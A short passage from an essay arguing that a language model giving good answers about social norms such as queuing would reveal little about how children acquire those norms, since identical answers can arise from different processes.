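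None of this would show how people do it, because the same answers can come from different processes. A calculator computes seven times eight, while a schoolchild may have memorized the answer. Language models also learn from text by people who already have norms and constantly argue about them. A model might therefore give good answers about queuing by drawing on what people have already learned and written down. We would learn little from this about how a child who hasn't read any of that text comes to know that one must wait for ice cream.
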